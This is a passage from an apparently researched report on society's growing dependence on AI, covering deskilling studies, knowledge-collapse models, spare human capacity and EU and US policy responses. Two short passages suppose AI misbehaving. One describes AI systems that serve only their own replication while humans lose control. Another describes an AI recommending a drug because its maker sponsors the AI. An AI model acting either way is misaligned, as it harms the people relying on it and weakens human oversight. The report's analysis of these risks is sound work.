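Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where AI mainly complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice. If so, firms may keep experienced staff but stop training replacements, and a shortage of human providers would appear only when those staff retire.

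AI may not be the only cause of the employment gap for young workers, or a cause at all. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, and some of the difference between occupations predates ChatGPT. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that most of that discrepancy is in education, health care and public administration. The figures are therefore a particularly uncertain guide to hospitals.

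Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was seeking work. They found no significant increase compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They still found no significant increase when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

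Both findings could be correct. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a restaurant manager doesn't raise the unemployment rate, but one fewer person is learning to program. Low unemployment is therefore good evidence that people can still earn a living, but poor evidence that customers can still find people able to do the work that AI now does.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

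Stack Overflow, a website where volunteers answer technical questions, gave programmers a large human alternative to AI. Users asked more than 100,000 questions there in November 2022 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow had been falling for years before ChatGPT, and many users disliked the site's strict moderation, so AI did not cause all of the decline. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

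The volunteers were unpaid, so the price limit cannot explain why people left the site. AI gave faster answers, and programmers who used it weren't scolded for asking a duplicate question. But volunteers need questions to answer, and people who came to ask one might also answer someone else's. Each programmer who sensibly chose to ask AI therefore made the site less useful to everyone else.

The old answers are still online, and AI models learned from them. A programmer who lost access to AI tomorrow could still look up a problem from 2019. She would find less help with software released this year, and if she posted a question, she might wait a long time for a reply.

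### A professional who relies on AI

Human professionals can survive under the price limit by using AI themselves. Suppose the translator has AI produce the first draft for $20 and spends one hour checking it, at $30. The customer pays $50 instead of $300, and the translator earns as much per hour as before. Customers may well prefer this to AI alone, because someone with a reputation to lose has read the contract. Translators who refuse to use AI then have to compete both with AI and with colleagues who use it.

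The number of translators might then stay the same even though the market had lost most of its ability to manage without AI. Ten translators who each spend ten hours a day checking drafts can complete 100 jobs a day. If AI becomes unavailable, they can complete 10 a day if they are still able to translate unaided, and none if they are not. In the second case, they were not human providers in the strict sense even while business was good.

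They also offer less of a second opinion than their number suggests. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, and a doctor working alone is wrong in 10, independently of the AI. A patient who asks both will get two wrong answers in only 0.5 cases, so the doctor's disagreement exposes 4.5 of the AI's 5 errors. Now suppose the doctor consults the same AI, repeats its answer in four cases out of five, and thinks independently about the fifth. Both answers are then wrong in

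0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 4.1 cases,

and the doctor exposes fewer than one of the five errors. A patient who visited three such doctors might take their agreement as strong confirmation, although most of it would come from one model.

Such a doctor is still useful because she can examine the patient, take responsibility for the decision and refuse to prescribe a drug that the AI recommends merely because the drug's maker sponsors the AI. If she reaches a diagnosis before looking at the AI's, she is an independent alternative to it, at least in those cases. But this takes longer, and a clinic that pays her by the case gives her a reason to look at the AI's answer first, or to delegate the decision entirely, as most human experts in Erlei's experiments did.

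## Will people keep the skill to solve problems without AI?

Professionals who use AI every day can take over from it only while they can still do the work unaided. Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice, or never acquiring it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a strict test under which people have lost skill if they make worse decisions without AI than they would have made had they never used it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a history of AI use, so a study needs a good comparison group, and few studies have one.

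### Doctors who got used to AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study comparing colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such software. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

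The season or the mix of patients could also explain the drop of 6 percentage points in a few months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, but a modest fall could easily go unnoticed with so few patients.

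A Norwegian trial had a better design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the AI software. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
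| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

This result is reassuring but does not rule out some loss of skill. The statistical uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also found no more growths with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

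Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be real but temporary. That would reassure a hospital planning to end its AI contract, but not one whose AI suddenly failed, because its patients would at first get care closer to the Polish results. In both studies, the doctors still handled the camera and watched the screen themselves. Radiologists who stopped reading scans altogether would lose far more practice.

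### Learning to program with AI

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills that experienced colleagues risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this on 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a set of Python tools for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

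The programmers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. (The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions for the AI. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned a good deal from working through those errors.

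How people used the assistant seems to have greatly affected their scores. The four who left all the coding to it finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as the people without AI. The two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

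The experiment took about an hour, and none of the participants needed Trio for their jobs. It shows that people can finish a task with AI and learn little from it, but leaves open whether they could learn Trio later if they had a reason to.

### Answers or hints

Larger trials have found losses after even shorter use. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5 and some without, and then everyone worked on three more without it. Those who had been given GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for those who never had it. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone bad at fractions could have passed that filter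 by copying from the AI.

In the second experiment, the filter was a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and people without AI solving 77%, so the flaw had probably inflated the first result. Most AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. These two groups of AI users had done about equally well on the early test, but again they had chosen their own approach.

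People don't forget fractions in 15 minutes. Some participants may have been unwilling to start working rather than unable to, since they got the same pay whether or not they tried and the AI was removed without warning. People would presumably try harder in an emergency, though a habit of giving up early would be a disadvantage.

AI can also teach. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials in which results varied widely with what the AI did. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school mathematics students either ordinary GPT-4, a version that offered hints instead of solutions, or no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. Those with the hints did 127% better in practice and about the same in the exam. The comparison between the two versions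 isn't quite fair because, as Gao (2025) notes in *Artificial or Human Intelligence?*, the version with hints had the correct solutions to work from, while ordinary GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong.

Other trials in Fan's review found outright gains. In one with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised participants' scores when they later worked without it by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the others. Most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy. They did the work themselves while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

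Students don't necessarily choose to learn that way. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, then did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. Much else changed in schools over those years, but it is hard to explain why the results moved in opposite directions unless students were using AI on the unsupervised tests.

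Fan concludes that nobody knows whether AI is eroding skill across whole populations. The trials measure what people can do without AI, but only in small groups, and the records of millions of AI conversations don't measure it.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

A person's skill also matters to others if people learn from one another. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a society in which good decisions need both general knowledge, which applies to everyone, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, such as a patient's symptoms. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can do nothing with the symptoms.

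When people work on a problem, they learn about that problem and also add to the knowledge others can use. A doctor who puzzles over a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. Her reward comes from treating the patient, and her contribution to medicine is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when she decides how hard to work.

The AI in the basic model gives advice on the particular case and adds nothing to general knowledge. The more accurate the advice, the less a doctor gains from puzzling over the case herself, and the less she does it. General knowledge meanwhile goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments appear. If X is the precision of general knowledge today, its precision in the next period follows from

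1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²,

where e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who share what they learn, λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and Σ² is how much the world changes between periods. Less effort now means less general knowledge later. Less general knowledge in turn makes the details of a case less useful, which reduces effort again.

Whether this spiral can end in collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward, which is called its elasticity. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10% fall in the reward reduces effort by about a third.

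The number comes from what happens when little general knowledge is left. Suppose an already small stock shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of its size, so it falls to a ten-thousandth. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of its size, so it falls to a tenth. If the elasticity is 3, people's effort falls to a thousandth (0.1³), which is more than the ten-thousandth needed, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls to a hundred-thousandth (0.1⁵), which is too little, and the remaining knowledge disappears.

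When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome depends on how much general knowledge a society starts with. General knowledge stays high if it starts above a tipping point and gradually disappears if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond some level of accuracy, general knowledge collapses from any starting point.

Accurate AI can also make people worse off even without such a tipping point. Suppose a treatment works only if the doctor is right about both the disease and the patient. The figures below are invented and leave out the effort AI saves.

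| AI advice | Right about the patient | Right about the disease, in the long run | Treatment works, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| Fairly accurate | 85% | 85% | 72% |
| Very accurate | 97% | 60% | 58% |

When the very accurate AI arrives, general knowledge is still at 90%, so the success rate jumps to 87% and every doctor is right to use it. The decline to 58% comes later, and no doctor could prevent it alone by working harder. The last gains in accuracy add little to decisions that are already good, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. In the model, society is therefore best off with AI of limited accuracy, but better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare.

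### People who learn for other reasons

Collapse depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI makes it less rewarding, and nobody has measured this elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) make this gap one of their main criticisms in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, arguing that professional norms, curiosity and institutional obligations can sustain effort even when the reward falls. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, noting that compulsory years of medical training set a minimum for what doctors learn. Collapse is therefore less likely in medicine than in a field that anyone can enter with an AI subscription.

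Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that, despite the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, programmers may still be reasoning just as much, but in private chats and company wikis. Programmers may also spend the time they save on harder problems, whose solutions add to general knowledge. If they did this systematically, the model's central mechanism would fail. Private reasoning is a weaker objection, because other programmers can't read a private chat but the AI provider often can, so the knowledge might survive under the provider's control.

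In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the model's assumption that everyone lives for one period and works for the same reward. Real societies contain older people whose main contribution is to pass on what they know. Robbins cites research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues, who found that about a third of adult women in every population studied were past childbearing age and still productive. These older people teach because they care about their children, their apprentices or their reputation. AI that answers a doctor's question about a patient doesn't remove those motives.

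In the equation, these teachers add a fixed amount to general knowledge in every period, so it can no longer fall to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge also stays above zero when AI generates new knowledge, as it can in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof. In both cases, more accurate AI advice still reduces human effort and leaves general knowledge lower than it would be otherwise.

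Robbins's objection is a good one for the next twenty or thirty years. After that, the older generation will be people who were young in the 2020s. If they learned little because AI did the work, they will have less to pass on, even if they want to teach. People are also more curious about some subjects than others. Many study chess even though a machine would beat them, but few will study hospital payment systems for pleasure.

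### Why customers keep too little spare capacity

More reliable AI gives people less reason to learn to solve problems it already handles, much as it gave employees less reason to make an effort in Athey and colleagues' model. Gao notes that learning to solve a problem the AI gets right 99% of the time raises a student's chance of success by only 1 percentage point, while learning to solve one the AI can't solve raises it by 100 points but takes more work. Better AI therefore discourages learning among people less skilled than the AI, while more skilled people keep the same reward for learning.

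An organisation has to make a similar calculation about its staff. Suppose a failure of its AI would cost a hospital 1,000,000, and the hospital could avoid that loss by spending 20,000 a year to keep people who can do the work unaided. If the chance of a failure is 5% a year, the expected loss is

0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 a year,

and the capacity pays for itself. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected loss is only 5,000, and a manager who considers nothing but failures will save the 20,000. The two are equal at a 2% chance.

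The same people would also give the hospital a way to refuse a provider's terms. Suppose that doing the work unaided costs 100,000 a year more than using AI. Even if every AI provider raised its price, the hospital would pay at most 100,000 extra before it stopped buying. Without those people, it might have to pay 400,000 extra. If there is a 10% chance each year that prices rise to the limit, the capacity saves

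0.1 × (400,000 − 100,000) = 30,000 a year,

which is more than it costs, even if the AI never fails. This assumes that the staff could do the work for as long as the dispute lasted. A few people who can cover a weekend's outage are much less of a threat.

Managers can overlook this benefit because a price rise that never happened doesn't appear in any accounts. Part of the benefit also goes to others. Suppose the hospital's readers could handle urgent scans for its neighbours during a failure and save them 4,000,000. If the chance of a failure is 0.5% a year, the capacity is worth 25,000 a year to the whole area, but the hospital gets only 5,000 of that and pays the full 20,000 cost. If its neighbours all reason the same way, none of them will have readers when the AI fails.

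People who stop practising can lose their skill even if they stay employed. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that chooses how much to involve its workers in tasks that AI could do. More involvement lowers output now but builds skill for later. If involvement falls below a critical level, workers who are less capable than the AI get steadily worse. Workers who improve can move to another employer, so a firm that gives up output to build their skill may lose that skill to a competitor.

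### When failures become rare

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find a similar problem in a whole population. They model humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth, and ask which behaviour natural selection favours in each. Some people remain independent of AI, which reduces their number of offspring by a fraction c. The rest rely on AI and have more offspring when it works. The AI fails with probability p in each human generation, and then only the independent people have offspring.

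If a family line keeps a share f of its members independent, its long-run growth rate is

p × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf).

This is highest when f = p/c, or when everyone is independent if p is larger than c. Suppose independence reduces growth by 30%. Selection then favours a population in which half the people are independent if failures occur in 15% of generations, and a tenth if they occur in 3%. Unlike the hospital's spare capacity, this share never reaches zero, because a line without any independent members would die out in the first failure.

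A small share of people who can manage without AI may be enough to survive a failure but not to keep control. In the model, people limit the spread of AI systems that serve only their own replication, and this limit weakens as fewer people can manage without AI. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, the limit works only if more than 40% of people are independent. With c at 30%, keeping that many people independent would require failures in more than 12% of generations (0.4 × 0.3). If AI fails less often than that, people lose control without anyone deciding to give it up.

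Natural selection among humans is far too slow to determine what happens to AI in the coming decades. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Competition among firms works faster and could have a similar effect. A firm that drops its spare capacity grows faster in every year without a failure, and after ten such years it may have bought the firms that kept theirs. But the comparison is loose, because a firm can survive a bad failure and a regulator can require all firms to prepare for one.

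### Where the next experts will come from

Staff who can work without AI will need successors, but the work that used to train successors is often the first that AI takes over.

Suppose a trainee costs a firm 50,000 a year and does routine work worth 40,000, so training costs the firm a net 10,000 a year. If AI can do the same work for 5,000, the trainee's work is worth only 5,000 and the net cost of training rises to 45,000. Firms need experts as much as before, but each would now rather hire them from a competitor than train them. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI has already fallen, although AI may not be the only cause.

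In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that managers may not see the problem in time because AI produces plausible work. They assume that it has replaced the ability behind the work, so they hire fewer juniors. The remaining experts check the output and deal with unusual failures. Much of what these experts know has never been written down, such as why an old program has an exception that looks like a mistake. Juniors used to learn this by working beside them. Rohde presents no new data, and the examples come mainly from software. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a formal version of the argument by Enrique Ide, in which firms that automate entry-level tasks can slow long-term growth by interrupting how novices learn from experts.

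A fall in training can take years to reduce the number of experts, and years more to reverse. Imagine a profession with 3,000 experts, ten years of training and thirty-year careers. Each year 100 people start training, 100 qualify and 100 retire. If the number of new trainees falls to 50 a year in 2026, the number of experts stays at 3,000 until 2036, because people who started training earlier are still qualifying. It then falls by 50 a year. Even if the profession notices at once and returns to 100 new trainees a year in 2036, the first of these larger groups will not qualify until 2046, when there will be only 2,500 experts.

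AI might shorten the training. A junior doctor could practise on thousands of old cases with an AI that comments on her reasoning, much as Kumar's participants practised empathy. If training took five years instead of ten, trainees who started in 2036 would qualify in 2041, and the profession would lose 250 experts instead of 500. But somebody would still have to pay the trainees for those five years, when AI could do most of their work for less.

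## Which measures would keep the capacity to solve problems widely spread?

Many measures could keep the capacity to solve problems from being concentrated in a few firms. They include public funding for trainees and measures that make it easier to leave a provider or enter the market, help customers judge what they buy, or give people an income and some bargaining power if AI does their work. Most reduce dependence on a single firm, but far fewer do much to reduce dependence on suppliers that rival firms share or on AI in general.

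### Making it easier to leave

The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers the right to start switching providers at any time, on no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, according to *The digital decade and its transformative impact on cloud* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch, including for transferring the customer's data out of their systems.

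Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that other costs remain. Engineers have to test and reconnect the customer's applications, the customer may have to pay both providers for a while, and some features may have no equivalent in the new system. In the earlier example, where moving costs 30 and the rival's service is worth 5 a year less, provider A could take 45 over three years before the customer would leave. If 5 of the 30 were exit fees, the ban would only reduce the 45 to 40.

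The ban also gives less protection to customers who use two providers at once. A provider may still charge its actual costs when a customer copies data to a second service running in parallel, as a hospital would to prepare for an outage.

It is unclear how far these rules apply to hosted AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a dispute over whether many kinds of online software count as data processing services. *Cloud providers lose switching fees in January 2027, ACM guidance says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch regulator ACM published draft guidance in October 2026, with a 28-question checklist for contracts. The Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed amendments, would expressly allow proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early and would exempt some older contracts from most of the switching rules.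 EU institutions were still negotiating the package in late September, when Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* urged them to reconsider much of it.

The European Union's *DORA regulation* (2022), short for Digital Operational Resilience Act, requires banks and insurers that buy computer services for a critical function to have a documented and tested plan for moving to another provider or bringing the work in-house without disruption. It has applied since January 2025. The consultancy EY reports that every institution inspected so far had begun this work, but that they often weren't yet doing what their documents described. In several cases, staff had adjusted the documents shortly before the inspectors arrived.

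Even a good plan for switching AI providers can fail if too many banks switch to the same provider at once. Suppose 40 banks all plan to move from provider A to provider B, which has room for ten. Each plan works when tested alone, but 30 banks have no replacement when A fails. The European Central Bank warned in research published on 18 November that financial firms which share a few AI suppliers could run into trouble together, even if they use AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

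DORA partly addresses this by letting European authorities oversee critical suppliers directly. They can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and in some circumstances impose penalties. In November 2025 they designated 19 such suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, though officials at a conference on 2 December expected specialist AI developers to qualify in future. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that risk managers doubt how much control the designations give Europe over American cloud companies.

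DORA does not require a bank to keep people who can do the work. A bank can bring a function in-house by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

### Letting rivals in

Merger control lets a competition authority stop a leading firm from buying a rival that might later overtake it. According to the American advocacy group Public Knowledge, Facebook was struggling with the shift to mobile phones when it bought Instagram in 2012, and Instagram was doing well. US regulators allowed the purchase, sued years later to undo it, and lost in November 2025.

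AI companies have often gained influence over one another through investments and cloud contracts rather than mergers, and merger law may not cover these arrangements. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Goldstein and Salib would mostly leave this market alone for now. Public Knowledge replies that even a rival that never overtakes the leader can make the leader more attentive to its customers.

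An authority can also make a dominant firm share its technology. In 1956, a US antitrust settlement required the telephone monopoly AT&T to license all of its more than 7,800 patents free of charge. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that later inventions building on those patents rose by 15% in fields outside telecommunications. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had invented the answering machine and kept it off the market because it feared harming its own business. A similar order could help if AI developers began to keep their best models for themselves.

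The precedent has limits. AT&T's monopoly profits had helped pay for the research. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by Martin Watzinger and colleagues, reports no increase in innovation within telecommunications, where AT&T kept its monopoly. Access to a dominant firm's technology may do little for competitors if that firm still controls the customers.

For AI, the equivalent control may lie with the cloud companies. Corrigan sets three policy goals: more competition among providers of computing power, fairer conditions for developers, and open distribution of their products. Stan (2026) reports in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that in October 2026 the European Commission had a draft decision to name Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers, firms that must follow special competition rules.

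Governments can also pay for an alternative. Switzerland has done so with Apertus, a language model from two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the training data, code and methods as well as the weights, so another institution could in principle rebuild the model or train a successor.

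*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, but that weaknesses on important tasks still limit its competitiveness. A weaker model can still help customers of stronger ones. In the earlier example, AI was worth 100 a year and doing without it was worth 20, so providers that all worsened their terms together could take up to 80. A free public model worth 70 would reduce that to 30.

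This holds only if the public model keeps working when the private ones do not. The Swiss team trained Apertus on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips. Public AI, a nonprofit service that gives people access to the model, lists Amazon Web Services and Intel among its partners. Apertus is therefore an alternative to any one AI developer, but only a partial one to the companies further up the supply chain. The EU has larger ambitions for its own computing capacity, but its proposed law drew a mixed response in June, according to Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026).

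The main drawback of open models is that anyone can use them. As Ibrahim (2026) explains in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web*, the abilities that help a small company defend its network can also help criminals attack it. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, which protects customers from having it withdrawn but makes a mistaken release hard to correct.

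### Helping customers judge the service

Experts solved the most problems under liability in the laboratory markets described earlier, though the software there prevented them from leaving a problem unsolved. Outside the laboratory, liability depends on courts. A new EU product liability directive counts software as a product, so a person injured by defective AI can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove a defect without excessive difficulty, a court may presume one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

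The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. A patient whose cancer an AI missed might have a claim, but a customer who received mediocre advice would not. Strict liability may also reduce competition, because a large company can pay for insurance and lawyers more easily than a new one.

Customers in Erlei's experiment benefited when an AI's objective was disclosed, though every disclosure there was true. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make clear that a person is dealing with an AI, which doesn't reveal what the AI is trained to pursue. A regulator could instead remove the conflict of interest. From the end of 2012, Britain banned the makers of investment products from paying commission to the advisers who recommended them. Advisers had less reason to favour one product over another, but many people with small savings went without advice because they were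 unwilling to pay a fee for it. A similar rule for AI could stop drug companies from sponsoring medical models, but it would not affect all AI providers' shared interest in keeping people reliant on AI.

Independent testing is expensive for a single customer. Suppose one product misses 5% of tumours and another misses 8%. A hospital would need about 1,000 scans known to contain tumours to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, assuming the two products' errors are unrelated. A national testing body could run the test once and share the results with every hospital. It could also identify the tumours that all products miss, which would show customers where a second AI provider would not help.

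Testers need access to the models, though, and Britain's AI Security Institute could not test Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic had not offered access. Testers also have to keep their test cases secret, or developers may train on them. Even after a hosted model passes, the provider can change it the next day.

### Keeping people able to do the work

In the example at the end of the previous section, AI raised the net cost of a trainee from 10,000 to 45,000 a year. A subsidy of 35,000 a year per trainee would restore the firm's old incentive to train. If 100 people start each year and training takes ten years, 1,000 are in training at any time, and the subsidy would cost 35 million a year, or less than 12,000 for each of the profession's 3,000 experts.

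The United States pays for much of its medical training in this way. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, supports hospital posts for new doctors, although Congress capped the number of posts in 1997. England had less success with apprenticeships. In 2017 the government began charging large employers a levy that they could recover by training apprentices. The number of new apprentices fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and employers spent much of the money on existing staff. A subsidy meant for young people therefore has to be restricted to them. It should probably also depend on what trainees can do without AI, since a firm could otherwise collect the money while AI did the trainees' work.

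Experienced staff need practice, as airlines learned with automatic flight controls. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, flying by hand, let the aircraft stall and never recovered it. All 228 people on board died. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often. Since 2019 it has required pilots to practise in a simulator for unreliable airspeed readings, stalls and other situations they must handle by hand.

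For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of the automation switched off. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more difficulty keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. If this applies to other professions, a doctor who watches an AI work all day may still be able to spot a tumour but lose some of her ability to reason about it.

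A hospital could have its doctors interpret one scan in 20 before they see the AI's answer. If this added four minutes to each of those scans, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would need about 330 extra hours of doctors' time. Patients would lose nothing, because the AI would still check every scan. Nobody knows whether one in 20 is enough to maintain the doctors' skills, and the hospital could find out only by measuring how well they do on those scans.

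A hospital could also switch its AI off for a day without warning, while doctors are still used to relying on it. The Polish colonoscopy results suggest that they would perform worst then. The drill would slow down care, but it would show whether the hospital can function without the AI. Some organisations have gone back to teaching an old skill in case the technology that replaced it fails. The US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping them, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS.

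A legal right to reach a person could create steady demand for human providers. EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with serious effects, with some exceptions. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, people can still ask for a human to intervene. Organizations could get around this by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

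In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. The court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even if the lender formally makes the final choice. But the ruling does not guarantee that the person who intervenes could assess a borrower without the score. A right to reach someone who only passes on AI output would preserve jobs but not the skills needed to do them.

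### A limit on accuracy, or better sharing of knowledge

A more drastic proposal comes from Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, in which accurate AI advice makes people learn less and general knowledge decays. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026) summarizes the proposal's two phases. The government would first halt agentic AI, here meaning AI that gives people recommendations for their own circumstances, until general knowledge had risen above the tipping point for collapse. It would then permanently limit the accuracy of the AI's recommendations to the level best for society in the long run.

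The invented figures in the earlier table illustrate the tradeoff. Just after the AI is introduced, treatment succeeds for 87% of patients with the very accurate AI and about 76% with the fairly accurate one. In the long run, the success rates are 58% and 72%. If AI were limited to the lower accuracy, treatment would therefore fail for 11 more patients in every 100 at first, and succeed for 14 more in every 100 later. The first group of patients would know exactly what they had lost because of the policy, while nobody could be sure that the later loss would have happened without it.

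Kallel and El Louadi consider the proposal politically infeasible. It would also be hard to carry out, because no regulator can measure the accuracy of AI on every question people ask, and people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded. A country that adopted the limit alone would be worse off at first, while its neighbours used better AI. The proposal is most useful as a precise statement of what the model implies, and it is a weak guide to policy until somebody measures how strongly people's effort responds to AI.

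Pooling what people learn is a safer choice because, in the model, it makes people better off whether or not there is a risk of collapse. If AI halves each person's effort, doubling the number of people who share what they learn keeps the amount added to general knowledge the same. According to the MIT summary, people can share what they learn through public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search.

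Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and anyone can search the reports. Hospitals could share difficult cases in a similar way, including those where a doctor and an AI disagreed. Kallel and El Louadi also favour this approach and stress that the pooled knowledge must be validated, since a forum full of unchecked AI answers would add little. However, AI can learn from the same reports and give people still less reason to study them. Pooling also preserves knowledge better than skill, so a junior doctor with a perfect archive may still be unable to read an urgent scan in five minutes.

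### Income when people's work is no longer needed

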